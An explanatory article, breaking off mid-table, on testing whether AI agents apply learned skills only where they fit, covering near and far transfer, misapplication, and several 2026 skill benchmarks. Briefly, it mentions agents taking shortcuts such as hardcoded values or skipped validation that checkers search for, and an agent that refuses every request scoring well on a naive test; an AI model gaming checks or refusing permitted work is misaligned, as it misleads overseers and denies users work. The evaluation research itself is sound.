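# Testing whether an AI system uses a learned skill only where it applies: near-transfer and far-transfer evaluations

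## Learned artifacts and what it means to misapply one

Near-transfer and far-transfer evaluations test whether an AI agent uses a learned skill on tasks where it applies and not on others. An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, such as reading files, running commands or issuing payments. The software around the model, called the harness, supplies its tools, context and list of skills. Many agents now carry written knowledge from one task to the next, and knowledge that was right for earlier tasks can be wrong for a new one.

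A learned artifact is knowledge from earlier tasks that is stored for reuse outside the model's weights (the numbers set during training). Artifacts range from one-sentence lessons to long workflows. The most common kind is the skill, a document that the agent can load, with a name, a short description and a procedure. People also write skills by hand. Agents load and follow these in the same way, so experiments on hand-written skills are relevant to learned ones too.

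### From a finished task to a stored artifact

When an agent works on a task, it produces a trace, a record of every action it took and everything that came back. Most of a trace is useless for the next task. *A Comprehensive Survey of Agent Distillation across Models, Artifacts, and Harnesses* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) works through an example in which a coding agent adapts a repository to a new release of a software library that removes a function. The agent reproduces the failure and replaces the function everywhere. One targeted test passes, but the full test suite fails because the change broke something else. The agent then undoes the change, writes a small local wrapper instead, and passes every test.

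Turning this trace into an artifact takes two steps. Selection removes incidental material such as temporary file paths, and abstraction separates the general lesson from the details of the repository. The resulting debugging strategy is to reproduce the failure first, keep edits local, run the targeted test before the full suite, and roll back if something else breaks. Another agent can follow this strategy in a repository where the original patch would be useless.

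Abstraction can also lead to misapplication, because the details it removes may include the reason the procedure worked. Luo and colleagues argue that an artifact must keep the assumptions behind it, since an action that is useful in one state may be destructive in another. Everyday practice is less strict about this. Anthropic, which introduced the skill format, advises users in *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) to ask the agent to write its successful approaches and common mistakes into a skill as they work together. O'Reilly's *agent skills work* warns that skills extracted from a finished workflow in this way often cover the main path and miss the exceptions.

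Take an invented example. A shop's support agent has handled a few hundred refund requests on domestic retail orders, and from these it has written a skill called refund-approval. The description reads: "Checks and approves refunds. Use when a customer asks for money back." The procedure has four steps:

1. Find the customer's payment.
2. Confirm that the request came within 30 days of the charge.
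3. Confirm that the shop has not already refunded it.
4. Approve amounts up to $200 and pass larger ones to a supervisor.

The agent made the skill from a set of domestic retail orders, which is the skill's training domain. None of those orders happened to involve a warranty, so the procedure has no step for one.

### How the agent finds the artifact again

An agent cannot keep every stored procedure in view. Its context, the text that the model can take into account at once, is limited, and long text is expensive to process. Anthropic's answer is progressive disclosure, which reveals a skill in stages:

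1. At startup the harness places the name and description of every installed skill in the model's instructions.
2. When a task arrives, the model compares it with those descriptions. If a skill looks relevant, the model opens the file, and the full procedure enters its context.
3. If the procedure points to further files, such as a script or a guide to filling in forms, the agent opens them only when it needs them.

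The Agent Skills *Specification*, which documents an open format, lists the name and description at about 100 tokens (words or parts of words) and recommends fewer than 5,000 for the procedure. If a skill is near that limit, the agent has seen only about a fiftieth of its text when deciding whether to open the file.

*Skill-Use* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of how agents use skills, represents a skill in this arrangement as a pair *s* = (*m*, *p*), where *m* is the metadata (name, description and file path) and *p* is the procedure. The agent begins with the user's request *q*, an environment *E* of files and tools, and the metadata *m*, but not *p*. If someone later adds a warranty exception to the refund-approval procedure, an agent deciding whether to open the file still cannot see the exception.

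An agent first decides whether to open a skill file, then whether to follow it. It may open refund-approval, read the exception and decide not to use the skill. Han and colleagues record only the first decision in their Trigger measure, which is 1 if the agent retrieved the skill file at any point in the run and 0 otherwise. It is easy to find in a log whether the agent opened the file, but harder to establish whether it then followed the procedure.

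In a large library, an agent must first find the right skill. Liu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild*, collected 34,198 skills from public repositories and added skills that people had written for particular test tasks. A direct search by embedding, a numerical representation of a text's meaning, placed 47.0% of the purpose-written skills in the top five results. This rose to 63.1% when an agent using the same kind of search could reword its query and inspect the candidates, and to 65.5% when it could also search by keyword and look inside the procedures. These search tools score a skill by its similarity to the query, so a high-scoring skill may still have the wrong procedure for the task.

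### Relevance and applicability

A skill is relevant to a task if the two share a topic, but it is applicable only if an agent that follows its procedure properly gets a right result. *Towards Strategy-Level RSI for Skill-Augmented Agents* (2026) notes that being retrieved as relevant "only says that a Skill may apply". For example, Luo and colleagues point out that two library entries can be close together in embedding space yet need different versions of the same programming interface. *An Empirical Study of Agent Skills' Downstream Utility* (2026) compared the five marketplace skills ranked most relevant to each task. Higher-ranked skills were not necessarily more useful, and candidates for the same task differed in the conditions under which they applied.

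Formal definitions of a skill can include applicability. *Agent Skill Evaluation and Evolution* (Ding, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) defines a skill as *S* = (*C*, π, *T*, *R*), where π is the procedure, *T* determines when it is finished, and *R* is the interface through which the skill combines with others. The condition *C* takes the agent's observations and goal and returns 1 or 0. The paper calls this output relevance, but it is closer to applicability because it depends on the observed state as well as the goal. In an ordinary skill file, *C* is a sentence or two of description rather than a runnable function, so the model has to work out whether the condition is met.

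A skill's scope is the set of tasks for which the correct answer is 1. As refund-approval shows, the scope can include tasks outside the training domain and exclude tasks that seem to belong to that domain.

| | The refund procedure applies | The refund procedure does not apply |
|---|---|---|
| Close to the training domain | Another domestic order | An order under a warranty rule that overrides the refund rule |
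| Distant from the training domain | A subscription cancellation that needs the same checks | Drafting a press release |

Using the skill on another domestic order is near transfer, the easy case. Using it on the subscription cancellation is far transfer. The cancellation looks quite different because there is no parcel to return, but the customer wants the latest charge back, and the agent must check the payment, the date, any earlier refund and the amount. The press release has nothing to do with refunds.

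The warranty order is a near miss, a task that resembles the training domain but lies outside the skill's scope. Suppose a customer asks for a refund on a kettle that she bought nine days ago and that no longer heats. The agent can complete all four steps of refund-approval, but the warranty on this range of kettles requires the shop to offer a repair before it pays any refund. An agent that follows the procedure correctly would therefore wrongly approve the refund.

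Agent Skills' *Optimizing skill descriptions*, a guide for skill authors, recommends near misses as the most valuable negative tests. For a skill that analyses CSV files (plain-text tables), the guide says that a request for a Fibonacci function tests nothing. A request to load a CSV file into a database is a better test because the file type matches but the work is different. A careful reader can tell from the wording that this request is not for an analysis. The kettle case is harder because the customer may use exactly the same words as a customer with an ordinary refund, and the difference is in the order record.

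That matters for any check based only on the request. *Skill-V* (2026), a system for maintaining a skill library, has a language model label each candidate skill applicable, not applicable or uncertain, given the task objective and the skill's declared scope. The prompt instructs the model not to require that a precondition already holds. This is sensible, because refund-approval is still in scope when a customer has yet to give an order number; the agent can ask for it. In the kettle case, the model would probably still label refund-approval applicable, since the objective is a refund and the skill's declared scope is refunds.

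### Four outcomes, and two ways to decline

On any one task the skill either applies or does not, and the agent either uses it or declines it. That gives four outcomes:

- Correct use: the agent runs the refund checks on another domestic order, or on the subscription cancellation.
- Missed use: the skill applies, but the agent leaves it unopened, perhaps because the word "subscription" appears nowhere in the description.
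- Misapplication: the agent uses the skill outside its scope and refunds the kettle.
- Correct declining: the agent leaves refund-approval alone and follows the warranty rule, or writes the press release.

Rewording a skill's description to reduce one of the two errors can increase the other. Anthropic's *Improving skill-creator*, on a tool for writing and testing skills, notes that a description that is too broad causes false triggers, while one that is too narrow keeps the skill from ever triggering. Missed use is common even when the right skill is available. When Liu and colleagues placed purpose-written skills directly in the agent's environment and let the model choose which to load, Claude Opus 4.6 loaded all of them in only 49% of runs.

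Missed use is not always harmful. According to the Agent Skills guide, agents tend to consult a skill only when they can't handle a task alone, and an agent that already knows how to check a simple refund loses little by not reading the file. The harm from misapplication also varies. Opening refund-approval before writing a press release wastes some tokens, while issuing a refund the shop did not owe loses the shop money. An ill-fitting skill can also leave an agent worse off than having no skill, an effect called negative transfer.

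Declining here means that the agent leaves the skill unused and attempts the task by other means. It differs from abstention, in which the agent declines the task itself by giving no answer or handing the work to someone else. *AgentAbstain* (2026) is a benchmark that uses 263 pairs of tasks to test whether agents abstain when they should. About half of the pairs involve tools that change something, for example by sending an email or deleting a file.

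In the kettle case, the agent should carry on with the task without using the artifact. If it cannot find the warranty terms, it should decline the task too and pass the customer to a colleague. An agent can also use the artifact and decline the task, as when a $300 refund reaches step four and goes to a supervisor. A test that counts only whether the agent avoided the skill gives full marks to an agent that refuses every request, so a suite also has to record what happened to the task.

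### Why tasks from the training domain cannot show misapplication

For each task, *a* = 1 if the skill applies and *u* = 1 if the agent uses it, and each is 0 otherwise. The misapplication rate is the number of tasks with *u* = 1 and *a* = 0, divided by the number with *a* = 0. If the shop tests its agent on fifty more domestic orders of the kind that produced the skill, every order has *a* = 1, so the denominator is zero and the rate is undefined rather than low. An agent that opens refund-approval for every message can score fifty out of fifty on this test. An agent that checks each order for exceptions can't score higher, and it may score lower if its caution leads it to skip the skill once or twice.

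Random sampling from a broader stream of domestic orders helps only a little. If one order in a hundred falls under a warranty rule, fifty random orders will contain no such case about 60% of the time (0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61). When the sample does include one, it appears as a single failure among fifty and looks like an ordinary mistake.

Adding press releases gives the rate a denominator, but an agent could still get both the domestic order and the press release right by following the rule "use the skill if the task looks like a domestic order." That rule would fail on the kettle and the subscription. A suite needs both of these cells of the table because only they distinguish an agent that judges whether the skill applies from one that judges resemblance.

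Published benchmarks also fail to detect overuse of a skill unless their designers add tasks where the skill doesn't apply. Han and colleagues built all 177 of their main tasks inside the declared scope of a skill, so an agent that opened the skill every time would have earned a perfect Trigger score. To test whether agents would leave a skill unopened, they had to write 53 more tasks whose topics overlapped a skill but whose outputs did not need its procedure. *SWE-Skills-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of software engineering skills, derives its requirements from the skills themselves and acknowledges that these requirements test each skill's stated function rather than the natural mix of requests.

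Even when they have the right tasks, researchers differ over what to measure. Some measure how much the artifact raises success and how far from the training domain the benefit lasts. Others measure whether the agent leaves the artifact alone on tasks outside its scope. A third group measures the difference between a run with the artifact and an otherwise identical run without it, because an agent may succeed or fail for reasons unrelated to the artifact. A fourth scores the agent's choice of whether to use the artifact, counting missed use and misapplication as separate errors, each with its own penalty.

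## How task suites are built at graded distances from the training domain

To measure any of these things, researchers need test tasks whose distance from the training domain they know in advance. Psychologists had the same need when they studied what people carry over from one problem to the next, and two of their papers are a good guide to what an agent suite has to contain.

### Water jars and the dimensions of transfer

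In 1942 the psychologist Abraham Luchins published *Mechanization in Problem Solving*, a study of people who learn a procedure and keep using it when they no longer should. He gave them puzzles in which they had to measure out a given amount of water using jars of known capacity and an unlimited supply of water. After a warm-up with two jars, he gave them five practice puzzles with three jars that all had the same solution: fill jar B, pour off enough to fill A once and C twice, and keep the rest (*B* − *A* − 2*C*).

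| Puzzle | A | B | C | Amount wanted | *B* − *A* − 2*C* | One-step method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (practice) | 21 | 127 | 3 | 100 | 100 | none |
| 3 (practice) | 14 | 163 | 25 | 99 | 99 | none |
| 4 (practice) | 18 | 43 | 10 | 5 | 5 | none |
| 5 (practice) | 9 | 42 | 6 | 21 | 21 | none |
| 6 (practice) | 20 | 59 | 4 | 31 | 31 | none |
| 7 | 23 | 49 | 3 | 20 | 20 | *A* − *C* |
| 8 | 15 | 39 | 3 | 18 | 18 | *A* + *C* |
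| 9 | 28 | 76 | 3 | 25 | 42 | *A* − *C* |
| 10 | 18 | 48 | 4 | 22 | 22 | *A* + *C* |
| 11 | 14 | 36 | 8 | 6 | 6 | *A* − *C* |

Most people who had done the practice puzzles used the long formula on puzzles 7 and 8, although a single addition or subtraction would have worked. More than half of them then failed puzzle 9, where the formula gives 42 instead of 25. In a comparison group that skipped the practice, almost everyone used the short method and solved puzzle 9.

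Puzzle 9 is a near miss because it looks exactly like the practice puzzles but the formula doesn't solve it. The formula works on puzzles 7 and 8 but takes more steps than necessary, and Luchins could detect the habit there only because he recorded how people reached the answer. He also needed the comparison group, because without it the failures on puzzle 9 might have meant only that the puzzle was hard.

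Luchins varied only the numbers in the puzzle, but most real tasks differ from the training domain in several ways at once. Susan Barnett and Stephen Ceci argued in *When and Where Do We Apply What We Learn?* (2002) that psychologists disagreed about far transfer partly because they meant different things by "far". They divided the content of what a person transfers into three dimensions, and the context in which the person uses it into six. Each of the nine has a counterpart for an agent with a stored artifact.

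| Dimension | Human learner | Agent with an artifact |
|---|---|---|
| Content: learned skill | A fixed procedure or a general principle | Four refund steps, or the lesson "look for exceptions before paying" |
| Content: performance change | Speed, accuracy or approach | Fewer steps, more tasks solved, or a different method |
| Content: memory demands | Carry out a known method, recognise which one fits, or recall it unprompted | Follow a procedure already in context, pick one from a list, or search a library |
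| Context: knowledge domain | Biology or economics | Refunds or staff expenses |
| Context: physical | Classroom or home | A different harness or set of tools |
| Context: temporal | The same day or years later | The same week, or after the shop has changed its rules |
| Context: functional | Schoolwork or play | Paying a refund or auditing old ones |
| Context: social | Alone or in a group | One agent, or several that share the work |
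| Context: modality | Writing or speech | An email, a spreadsheet or a screenshot |

A task can be near the training domain on one dimension and far from it on another. Memory demands need particular care in agent tests, because if the harness has already put the procedure in the agent's context, the agent only has to carry it out, and the test can't show whether the agent would have chosen it unprompted.

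### From source tasks to controls

Three benchmarks published in 2026 follow broadly the same procedure in building a suite, though they differ at nearly every step.

The designer first chooses the source tasks, from which the agent will make its artifact. *SkillEvolBench* (Lei, Wan and colleagues, 2026) collected workflows from public skill libraries and practitioners' examples instead of taking tasks from existing benchmarks. It grouped the workflows by tools, kind of output and solution procedure, and kept groups whose procedure was specific enough to write down as a skill and general enough to work on more than one task. For *Managing Procedural Memory in LLM Agents*, Belikova, Parchiev and colleagues (2026) adapted 56 tasks from public sources, wrote 38 themselves and had a language model draft the other 288. *EvoAgentBench* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) started from 2,605 tasks in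 four existing benchmarks. Existing tasks make results easier to compare with earlier work, but models may have seen them during training. This can affect comparisons between methods, although Gao and colleagues argue that it only shifts all scores, because an artifact can't improve the score on a task whose answer the model already remembers.

Next, the designer writes down the structure that the target tasks will share with the source tasks. For refund approval, this structure is the four checks that come before any payout. A designer who skips this step tends to produce target tasks that share a topic with the source tasks but no procedure.

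With the structure written down, the designer can write targets at increasing distances:

1. Replay: the same domestic orders that produced the skill.
2. Unseen variant: a new domestic order, paid for partly with a gift card.
3. Distinct task with shared structure: the subscription cancellation.
4. Different domain: an employee's expense claim, which needs a receipt, a date within the limit, no earlier reimbursement and an amount below the approval threshold.

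Belikova and colleagues also deliberately leave procedural details out of the instructions for each target task. If the instructions included them, the skill would have nothing to add. For example, they may ask the agent to extract the transactions from a bank statement but not name a software library or explain what to do when a table runs over several pages.

The fourth step is to remove duplicates and leaked answers. If a source task reappears among the targets with new names, an agent can score well by copying its old answer. Belikova and colleagues rejected instructions that contained correct values or hints, and required every automatic checker to reject empty, constant and random outputs. Two authors also reviewed each of the 382 tasks. They report about 32 hours of review per person, or roughly five minutes per task, which is enough to catch an obvious leak but perhaps not a subtle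 one.

Information about the test can also leak into the artifact itself. In Gao and colleagues' setup, the people who build the benchmark see everything, but until the test begins, the methods under test see only the training tasks and the results of their own attempts at them. Lei and colleagues forbid the model that writes skills to store the answer to any particular task, but their prompt warns it that future tasks will contain traps for agents that blindly follow a workflow. This warning is a mild leak of the test's design, since a skill writer in ordinary use wouldn't get it.

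The designer then freezes the artifact. Lei and colleagues describe each change to the skill library during learning as *L*ₖ₊₁ = *U*(*L*ₖ, *H*), where *L*ₖ is the current library, *H* is the history of attempts and feedback, and *U* is the update rule. During the test, *L* stays fixed. If the agent could keep editing its skills, a success on the tenth target might come from something it learned on the ninth, and the score would depend on the order of the tasks.

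Last come the controls. The basic one is the same agent without the artifact. Gao and colleagues define the average gain from a method *m* as

Δₘ = (1/|*D*|) Σ [*r*ₘ(*x*) − *r*₀(*x*)],

where *D* is the set of test tasks, *r*ₘ(*x*) is the score on task *x* with the artifact, and *r*₀(*x*) is the score without it. The model, tools, time limit and scoring must be identical in both runs.

A zero gain is still ambiguous, because the source tasks may have contained nothing that could help. To rule this out, Gao and colleagues added a positive control called Anchor Skill. They wrote skills from the training tasks and used their own labels to give the agent the right one for each test task. This raised the score in all 24 combinations of three models, two harnesses and four domains, with average gains of 7.5, 10.5 and 5.8 points for the three models, so the training tasks did contain something useful.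 Three automatic methods had to find and deliver that useful content without the labels, and each lowered the score in at least four of the 24 combinations.

### Three ways to set the distance

The simplest way to set distance is for the designer to assign each task a level, as in the refund list above. A designer who understands the procedure can account for things a program would miss, such as a warranty rule. But levels have no unit, so the step from level two to level three may be much larger than the step from three to four. Tasks at higher levels may also simply be harder, rather than further from the training domain.

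Gao and colleagues define the distance between tasks by the operations they share. They ran three models on every source task and gave the traces and correct answers to a language model. It wrote cards describing reusable operations, which they call Abilities. Each card has a trigger, a procedure, supporting evidence and limits on where the procedure applies. It also records whether the operation is a method for solving the task, a guard against a recurring error or a way of organising the work.

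One card comes from a programming task about rotating strings of up to 500,000 characters. The agent understood the problem, but its program copied the whole string for every possible rotation, so the amount of work grew with the square of the string's length. The program passed the short public examples but ran out of time on a long hidden one. The card's advice is to use a matching algorithm whose work grows only in proportion to the length. Any other task that needs this correction has the same Ability, whatever its subject.

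This extraction produced 7,326 cards, many of them describing the same operation in different words. To merge them, Gao and colleagues used text similarity to find candidate pairs and had three language models judge whether each pair described the same operation. A human expert decided every case in which the three did not all agree to merge. Merging left 170 Abilities. Two tasks are linked in the graph if they share at least one sufficiently specific Ability. The split has 528 training tasks and 267 test tasks, and every test task is linked to at least one training task in its own region of the graph.

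This guarantees that there was something relevant to learn. But it gives little indication of how far a test task is from the training tasks, because a link is either present or absent. In web research, the average task is linked to about 231 of the other 571, or 40%. Two tasks that share only a general search strategy count as linked, just like two that share nearly every step. Counting shared Abilities would give only a slightly finer scale, since a task has fewer than three on average.

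The third way is to compare the text of the task descriptions. A program turns each description into an embedding and computes the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, *u* · *v* / (|*u*| |*v*|). A value near 1 means the descriptions are similar, so one minus the cosine serves as a distance. This method takes little compute, gives a continuous scale and works for any pair of tasks, but it measures wording and topic rather than procedure. Gao and colleagues use it only to find pairs of cards to examine.

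The refund examples show where the three ways would differ.

| Task | Designer's level | Shared operations | Text similarity to a domestic order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subscription cancellation | Distinct task, shared structure | Linked by the four checks | Moderate or low |
| Kettle under warranty | Out of scope, if the designer knows the warranty rule | Linked by the payment and date checks | High |
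| Press release | Different domain, out of scope | No link | Low |

The graph shows that the domestic order and the subscription are related, which a text comparison may miss. Neither automatic measure works for the kettle example, which shares both words and operations with the training domain. A card's boundary could include the warranty rule, but only if an agent had encountered a warranty in one of the source tasks. A suite therefore needs separate labels for distance and scope. A program can help assign the distance labels, but someone who knows the rules of the domain has to assign the scope labels.

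### Six roles and a frozen library

SkillEvolBench is the fullest example of levels assigned by a designer. It has 180 tasks in six environments: code, calls to online services, data processing, documents, research synthesis, and communication and scheduling. Each environment contains five families of tasks, and each family has a common procedure and six tasks with fixed roles. The agent learns from three of them and faces the other three as a test. One family concerns retrying a request to an online service that has failed:

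- Canonical (learning): wait for as long as the service specifies, then try again.
- Enriched (learning): handle an overloaded service by waiting longer after each failure, with some random variation.
- Variant (learning): retry a request that could take effect twice, using a key that lets the service recognise the repeat.
- Context shift (test): fix a data pipeline so that it retries only the step that failed.
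- Adversarial (test): deal with an expired login, where repeating the request is useless and the program has to renew its credentials.
- Composition (test): combine retries with a mechanism that stops calling a service that keeps failing.

In each environment, the agent first attempts all fifteen learning tasks. After each eligible attempt, a language model, called separately, reads a summary of the trace and the checker's feedback, then writes a skill, revises one or leaves the skill library unchanged. The harness then freezes the library, and the agent attempts the fifteen test tasks. Finally, the agent repeats the learning tasks with the frozen library, which is the replay level. The next environment starts with an empty library.

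Checking is stricter than comparing final answers because each task has public tests, hidden tests for unusual cases, and checks that search the trace for shortcuts, such as hardcoded values or skipped validation steps.

Lei and colleagues compared eight main conditions. In one, the agent has no skills. In another, the raw-trajectory control, it gets shortened traces of its attempts at the learning tasks in the same family instead of a skill written from them. Three conditions start from a hand-written skill that covers the canonical task but leaves known gaps. In the other three, a model writes the skill. In one of these, it writes the skill before any attempt. In the other two, it writes the skill after the canonical task and revises it either after later failures or after every later learning task.

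They ran these on ten models released up to early 2026, in three harnesses. The following success rates are for skills that a model wrote from experience, and are averages of their published results over the ten models.

| Role | No skill | Revised after failures | Revised after every learning task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning tasks (first attempt without skills, replay with them) | 40.1% | 44.1% | 43.1% |
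| Context shift | 38.3% | 37.0% | 40.7% |
| Adversarial | 43.7% | 38.3% | 41.0% |
| Composition | 22.0% | 21.0% | 23.7% |

The skills helped on the tasks that produced them but did little for the others. The contrast was clearest for Claude Opus 4.6 with skills revised after failures, whose score rose from 38.9% to 48.9% on the learning tasks but fell from 37.8% to 32.2% on the test tasks. In a suite with only the replay level, these skills would have looked like a clear success.

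The largest average loss came in the adversarial role, where following a familiar routine leads most directly to a wrong result. With skills revised after failures, six of the ten models did worse in this role than with no skills, three did the same and one did better. This pattern is consistent with misapplication but doesn't prove it, because the score doesn't distinguish an agent that failed by following a skill where it didn't apply from one that failed for another reason.

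Every level also needs its own no-skill control because, as the no-skill column shows, composition tasks are much harder than the learning tasks even for an agent that has learned nothing. If Lei and colleagues had reported only the runs with skills, the drop from 44.1% on replay to 21.0% on composition would have looked like a collapse of transfer. On composition, agents with skills score one percentage point lower than agents without them.

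Small differences in score should be treated with caution because each test role has 30 tasks, so one task moves a model's score by 3.3 points. Many of the changes for individual models amount to one or two tasks. The communication environment's composition tasks, which make up a sixth of that role, can't distinguish the conditions because no model solved any of them under any condition. Scores also varied far more by environment than by condition. Average success on the test tasks differed by 42.1 points between the easiest and hardest environments, and by 5.4 points between the best and worst conditions.

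Raw traces did better than most skills, averaging 37.6% over the three test roles, against 34.7% with no skill. Lei and colleagues conclude that writing a skill throws away details that later tasks need. This is plausible, but the raw-trace control has a second advantage. Its harness gives the agent traces from the right family, while an agent with skills has a library for the whole environment and must choose which ones to use. Separating the effect of lost detail from the difficulty of choosing would require a run in which the harness also supplies the right skill.

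### A new task, a new role or a new model

Belikova and colleagues built AFTER, a benchmark of 382 workplace tasks, to vary the context in which a skill is used. The tasks belong to six professional roles: data engineer, data scientist, generative AI engineer, infrastructure engineer, project manager and software engineer. They cover 22 skills; 318 tasks need one skill and 64 need two or three. The same skill serves different purposes in different roles. For example, a project manager uses the PDF skill to summarise a report for executives, and a data engineer uses it to extract figures from invoices. In Barnett and Ceci's terms, the functional context changes while much of the procedure stays the same.

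The designers attach the skills to each task in advance, so the agent does not have to find them. This separates the quality of a skill from the quality of the search, but it also means the agent never decides which skill to load.

AFTER has two scores. M1 is the average share of a task's automatic tests that the agent passes, and M2 is the share of attempts that pass all of them. An attempt that passes nine of ten tests counts as 0.9 toward M1 and 0 toward M2. The scores can move in opposite directions. With skills written by a language model, GPT 5.4 had a higher M2 than without skills (50.1% against 47.6%) but a lower M1 (77.5% against 81.6%).

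To test transfer between tasks, Belikova and colleagues split the tasks in each combination of role and skill, using half for learning, a quarter for tuning and a quarter for the final test. Five systems improved hand-written PDF, spreadsheet and presentation skills, using traces from either one source task or five. Gains on the source tasks poorly predicted gains on new ones. EvoSkill, working from one task, gained 14.9 points in M1 on the source tasks but lost 2.7 on the test tasks. Hermes, working from five tasks, gained only 3.7 points on the source tasks but 18.0 on the test tasks. Three of the five systems did better on the test tasks when they used five source tasks instead of one.

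A smaller experiment gives more consistent evidence that varied experience helps. Four programs or agents each rewrote the presentation and spreadsheet skills, and in all eight comparisons, skills rewritten from five source tasks did better than those rewritten from one. Each comparison used only three test tasks, so the direction of the effect is more credible than its size.

To test transfer between roles, the designers hold out whole roles. In their published example, a version of the PDF skill improved on project-manager tasks gained 11.7 points on other project-manager tasks, and a version improved on data-scientist tasks gained 6.2 points within that role. When Belikova and colleagues swapped the two versions, scores fell by between 4.8 and 7.5 points. The skill's name and file format stayed the same, but its effective scope narrowed to the role that had produced the traces. One skill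 and two roles can't show how common this is, but they do show that a skill with a general label such as "PDF skill" may not transfer between roles.

The third split changes the model. Barnett and Ceci's scheme has no dimension for this, because it describes human learners, who each use what they have learned themselves, whereas one model can follow a skill written from another model's traces. Skills built from several models' traces reached 73.1% on the test tasks, compared with 36.0% to 59.4% for skills built from a single model's traces. Traces from weaker models produced better skills than traces from stronger ones. Belikova and colleagues suggest that imperfect attempts contain more useful lessons. A strong model may also succeed without writing down the steps that a weaker one needs.

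None of the three benchmarks tests a skill in an entirely different domain, the fourth level in the refund list, so their results cover only near and middle distances. SkillEvolBench empties the library between environments, EvoAgentBench draws its links within each domain, and AFTER changes the role but keeps the skill's subject. Testing whether refund-approval helps with an expense claim would require a suite that carries one frozen library across domains.

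### Whether any task is best done without the artifact

A suite can cover every distance and still contain no task on which the agent ought to leave its artifact alone.

In SkillEvolBench, all three test roles call for the skill. Context-shift tasks hide the need for it in a larger request, adversarial tasks add tempting shortcuts, and composition tasks require it together with other skills. The expired login comes closest to an exception, because the family's skill is for server errors, an expired login isn't one, and a blind retry is the trap. But the checker scores only the finished task, so an agent that reads the skill, sees that it doesn't cover the case and renews the login gets the same score as one that renews it without opening the skill file. The benchmark therefore tests whether skills transfer, but it can't credit an agent for declining to use one.

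Belikova and colleagues tried to exclude such tasks by having reviewers accept a task only if success required the skills attached to it. The results suggest that the skills were not always required. On infrastructure tasks, GPT 5.4 Mini passed every test in 60.0% of attempts with no skill, 43.7% with hand-written skills and 48.7% with skills written by a language model. Over all tasks and thirteen models, hand-written skills changed the average M2 by less than a tenth of a point. The drops on infrastructure tasks are negative transfer, but they are not evidence of misapplication, because the skills were on topic and the harness, not the agent, chose to supply them. A sound procedure can also lower the performance of a model that already had a better one.

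Gao and colleagues exclude tasks with no links in the graph from the test set, because nothing in the training set would support them. Their positive control raised the score in every combination, so always loading the matching skill was a good policy, and an agent that didn't load it would usually have scored lower.

At each distance, the designer can add the missing tasks, on which the procedure gives a wrong result, without changing the source tasks, the frozen library or the controls. The designer then records which method the agent used as well as whether it succeeded. Luchins did both in 1942. His ninth puzzle looked like the others, but the procedure failed on it, and he recorded how each person solved it.

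## How much the artifact helps at each distance

The most direct way to judge an artifact is to run the agent with and without it at each distance from the training domain and compare success rates, since people store knowledge from earlier tasks to make later ones go better. On this view, misapplication needs no separate measure. Refunding the kettle fails the task and lowers the success rate, while needlessly reading refund-approval before writing a good press release leaves it unchanged.

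How often an agent uses its artifacts is a poor measure of how much they help. In *AutoRefine*, Qiu, Gao and colleagues (2026) compared systems that learned from the same 180 travel-planning tasks. Without artifacts, the agent solved 34.4% of the test queries. AgentFactory, which stores past solutions as small programs, ended with fifteen artifacts, a use rate of 86% and a success rate of 14%. The AutoRefine system also ended with fifteen artifacts and had a similar use rate, 96%, but its success rate was 89%.

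### Transfer gain

Suppose an agent makes a set of artifacts *A*ₛ from a source domain *s* and then attempts the tasks of a target domain *t*. The transfer gain is

*G*(*s*, *t*) = *P*(*t* | *A*ₛ) − *P*(*t*),

where *P*(*t*) is the agent's success rate on the target tasks without artifacts, and *P*(*t* | *A*ₛ) is its success rate on the same tasks with the frozen artifacts. If *G* is below zero, the result is negative transfer. The negative-transfer rate is the number of comparisons with a negative gain divided by the number of all comparisons. Some researchers compare pairs of domains, others single skills or single tasks, so two published rates are comparable only if they count the same thing.

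A source-by-target matrix shows the gain for each pair of domains. Qiu and colleagues built one using SkillFlow, a suite of 166 tasks that keep a workflow's sequence of steps but change its subject matter. They tested the agent with frozen artifacts from each of five domains on tasks from all five. The gains are in percentage points.

| Source of artifacts | Finance | Operations | Healthcare | Governance | Data and documents |
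|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 15.8 | 8.1 | 9.7 | 5.4 | 7.6 |
| Operations | 6.3 | 13.9 | 6.8 | 3.1 | 8.2 |
| Healthcare | 7.9 | 1.4 | 15.6 | 7.8 | 10.1 |
| Governance | 4.5 | 2.7 | 11.2 | 16.0 | 8.4 |
| Data and documents | 8.6 | 7.5 | 8.3 | 6.2 | 9.7 |
| Success without artifacts | 52.4% | 72.6% | 72.3% | 80.4% | 78.4% |

The diagonal from top left to bottom right shows the gains within a domain, and every other cell shows transfer between domains. Comparisons down a column are the safest because the tasks and the baseline stay the same. On operations tasks, for example, finance artifacts add 8.1 points and healthcare artifacts add only 1.4. Comparisons along a row need more care because some target domains leave little room for improvement. Finance and governance artifacts add almost the same number of points in their own domains, but the governance gain closes 82% of the gap between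 the baseline and a perfect score, while the finance gain closes 33%.

All 25 gains are positive. They average 14.20 points within a domain and 6.99 across domains, so changing the subject roughly halves the benefit. On data and document tasks, healthcare artifacts did slightly better than artifacts from the domain itself. This is the best evidence that distance alone is not a reason to reject an artifact. An agent that rejected all artifacts from other domains would have lost about seven points on average.

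Qiu and colleagues see the gap between 14.20 and 6.99 partly as a sign of what they call evidence-scope error, the use of a sound artifact outside the cases that justified it. The gap could also arise because a healthcare library contains fewer lessons that matter in operations, in which case having the library does the agent no harm. The matrix can't separate these explanations.

Qiu and colleagues also ran no repeats and have no record of how many tasks each cell is based on, so they claim only the direction and rough size of the effect. All five gains in a column share one baseline, so a baseline run that came out low by chance would raise all five. More importantly, SkillFlow's designers deliberately built targets that are far away in subject but still fit the same workflow, and the design includes nothing like the kettle under warranty.

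### The same subject through a different interface

A second matrix comes from *GRASP* (Moll, Corbeil and colleagues, 2026), a system that improves an agent by editing a small library of skills. In two of its main tests, the clinical benchmarks MedAgentBench and MedAgentBench-v2, the agent looks up patient records and enters orders on a server that uses FHIR, a standard format for health data. In a third, FHIR-AgentBench, the agent answers questions about similar records with different tools. As a control, Moll and colleagues trained a library on DBBench, a database benchmark with no medical content. They ran every library on the same model, gpt-oss-120b. The gains below are differences between their published average success rates.

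| Source of library | MedAgentBench | MedAgentBench-v2 | FHIR-AgentBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedAgentBench | +48.2 | +17.0 | −4.3 |
| MedAgentBench-v2 | +11.0 | +15.8 | −5.8 |
| FHIR-AgentBench | +4.7 | +6.1 | +6.7 |
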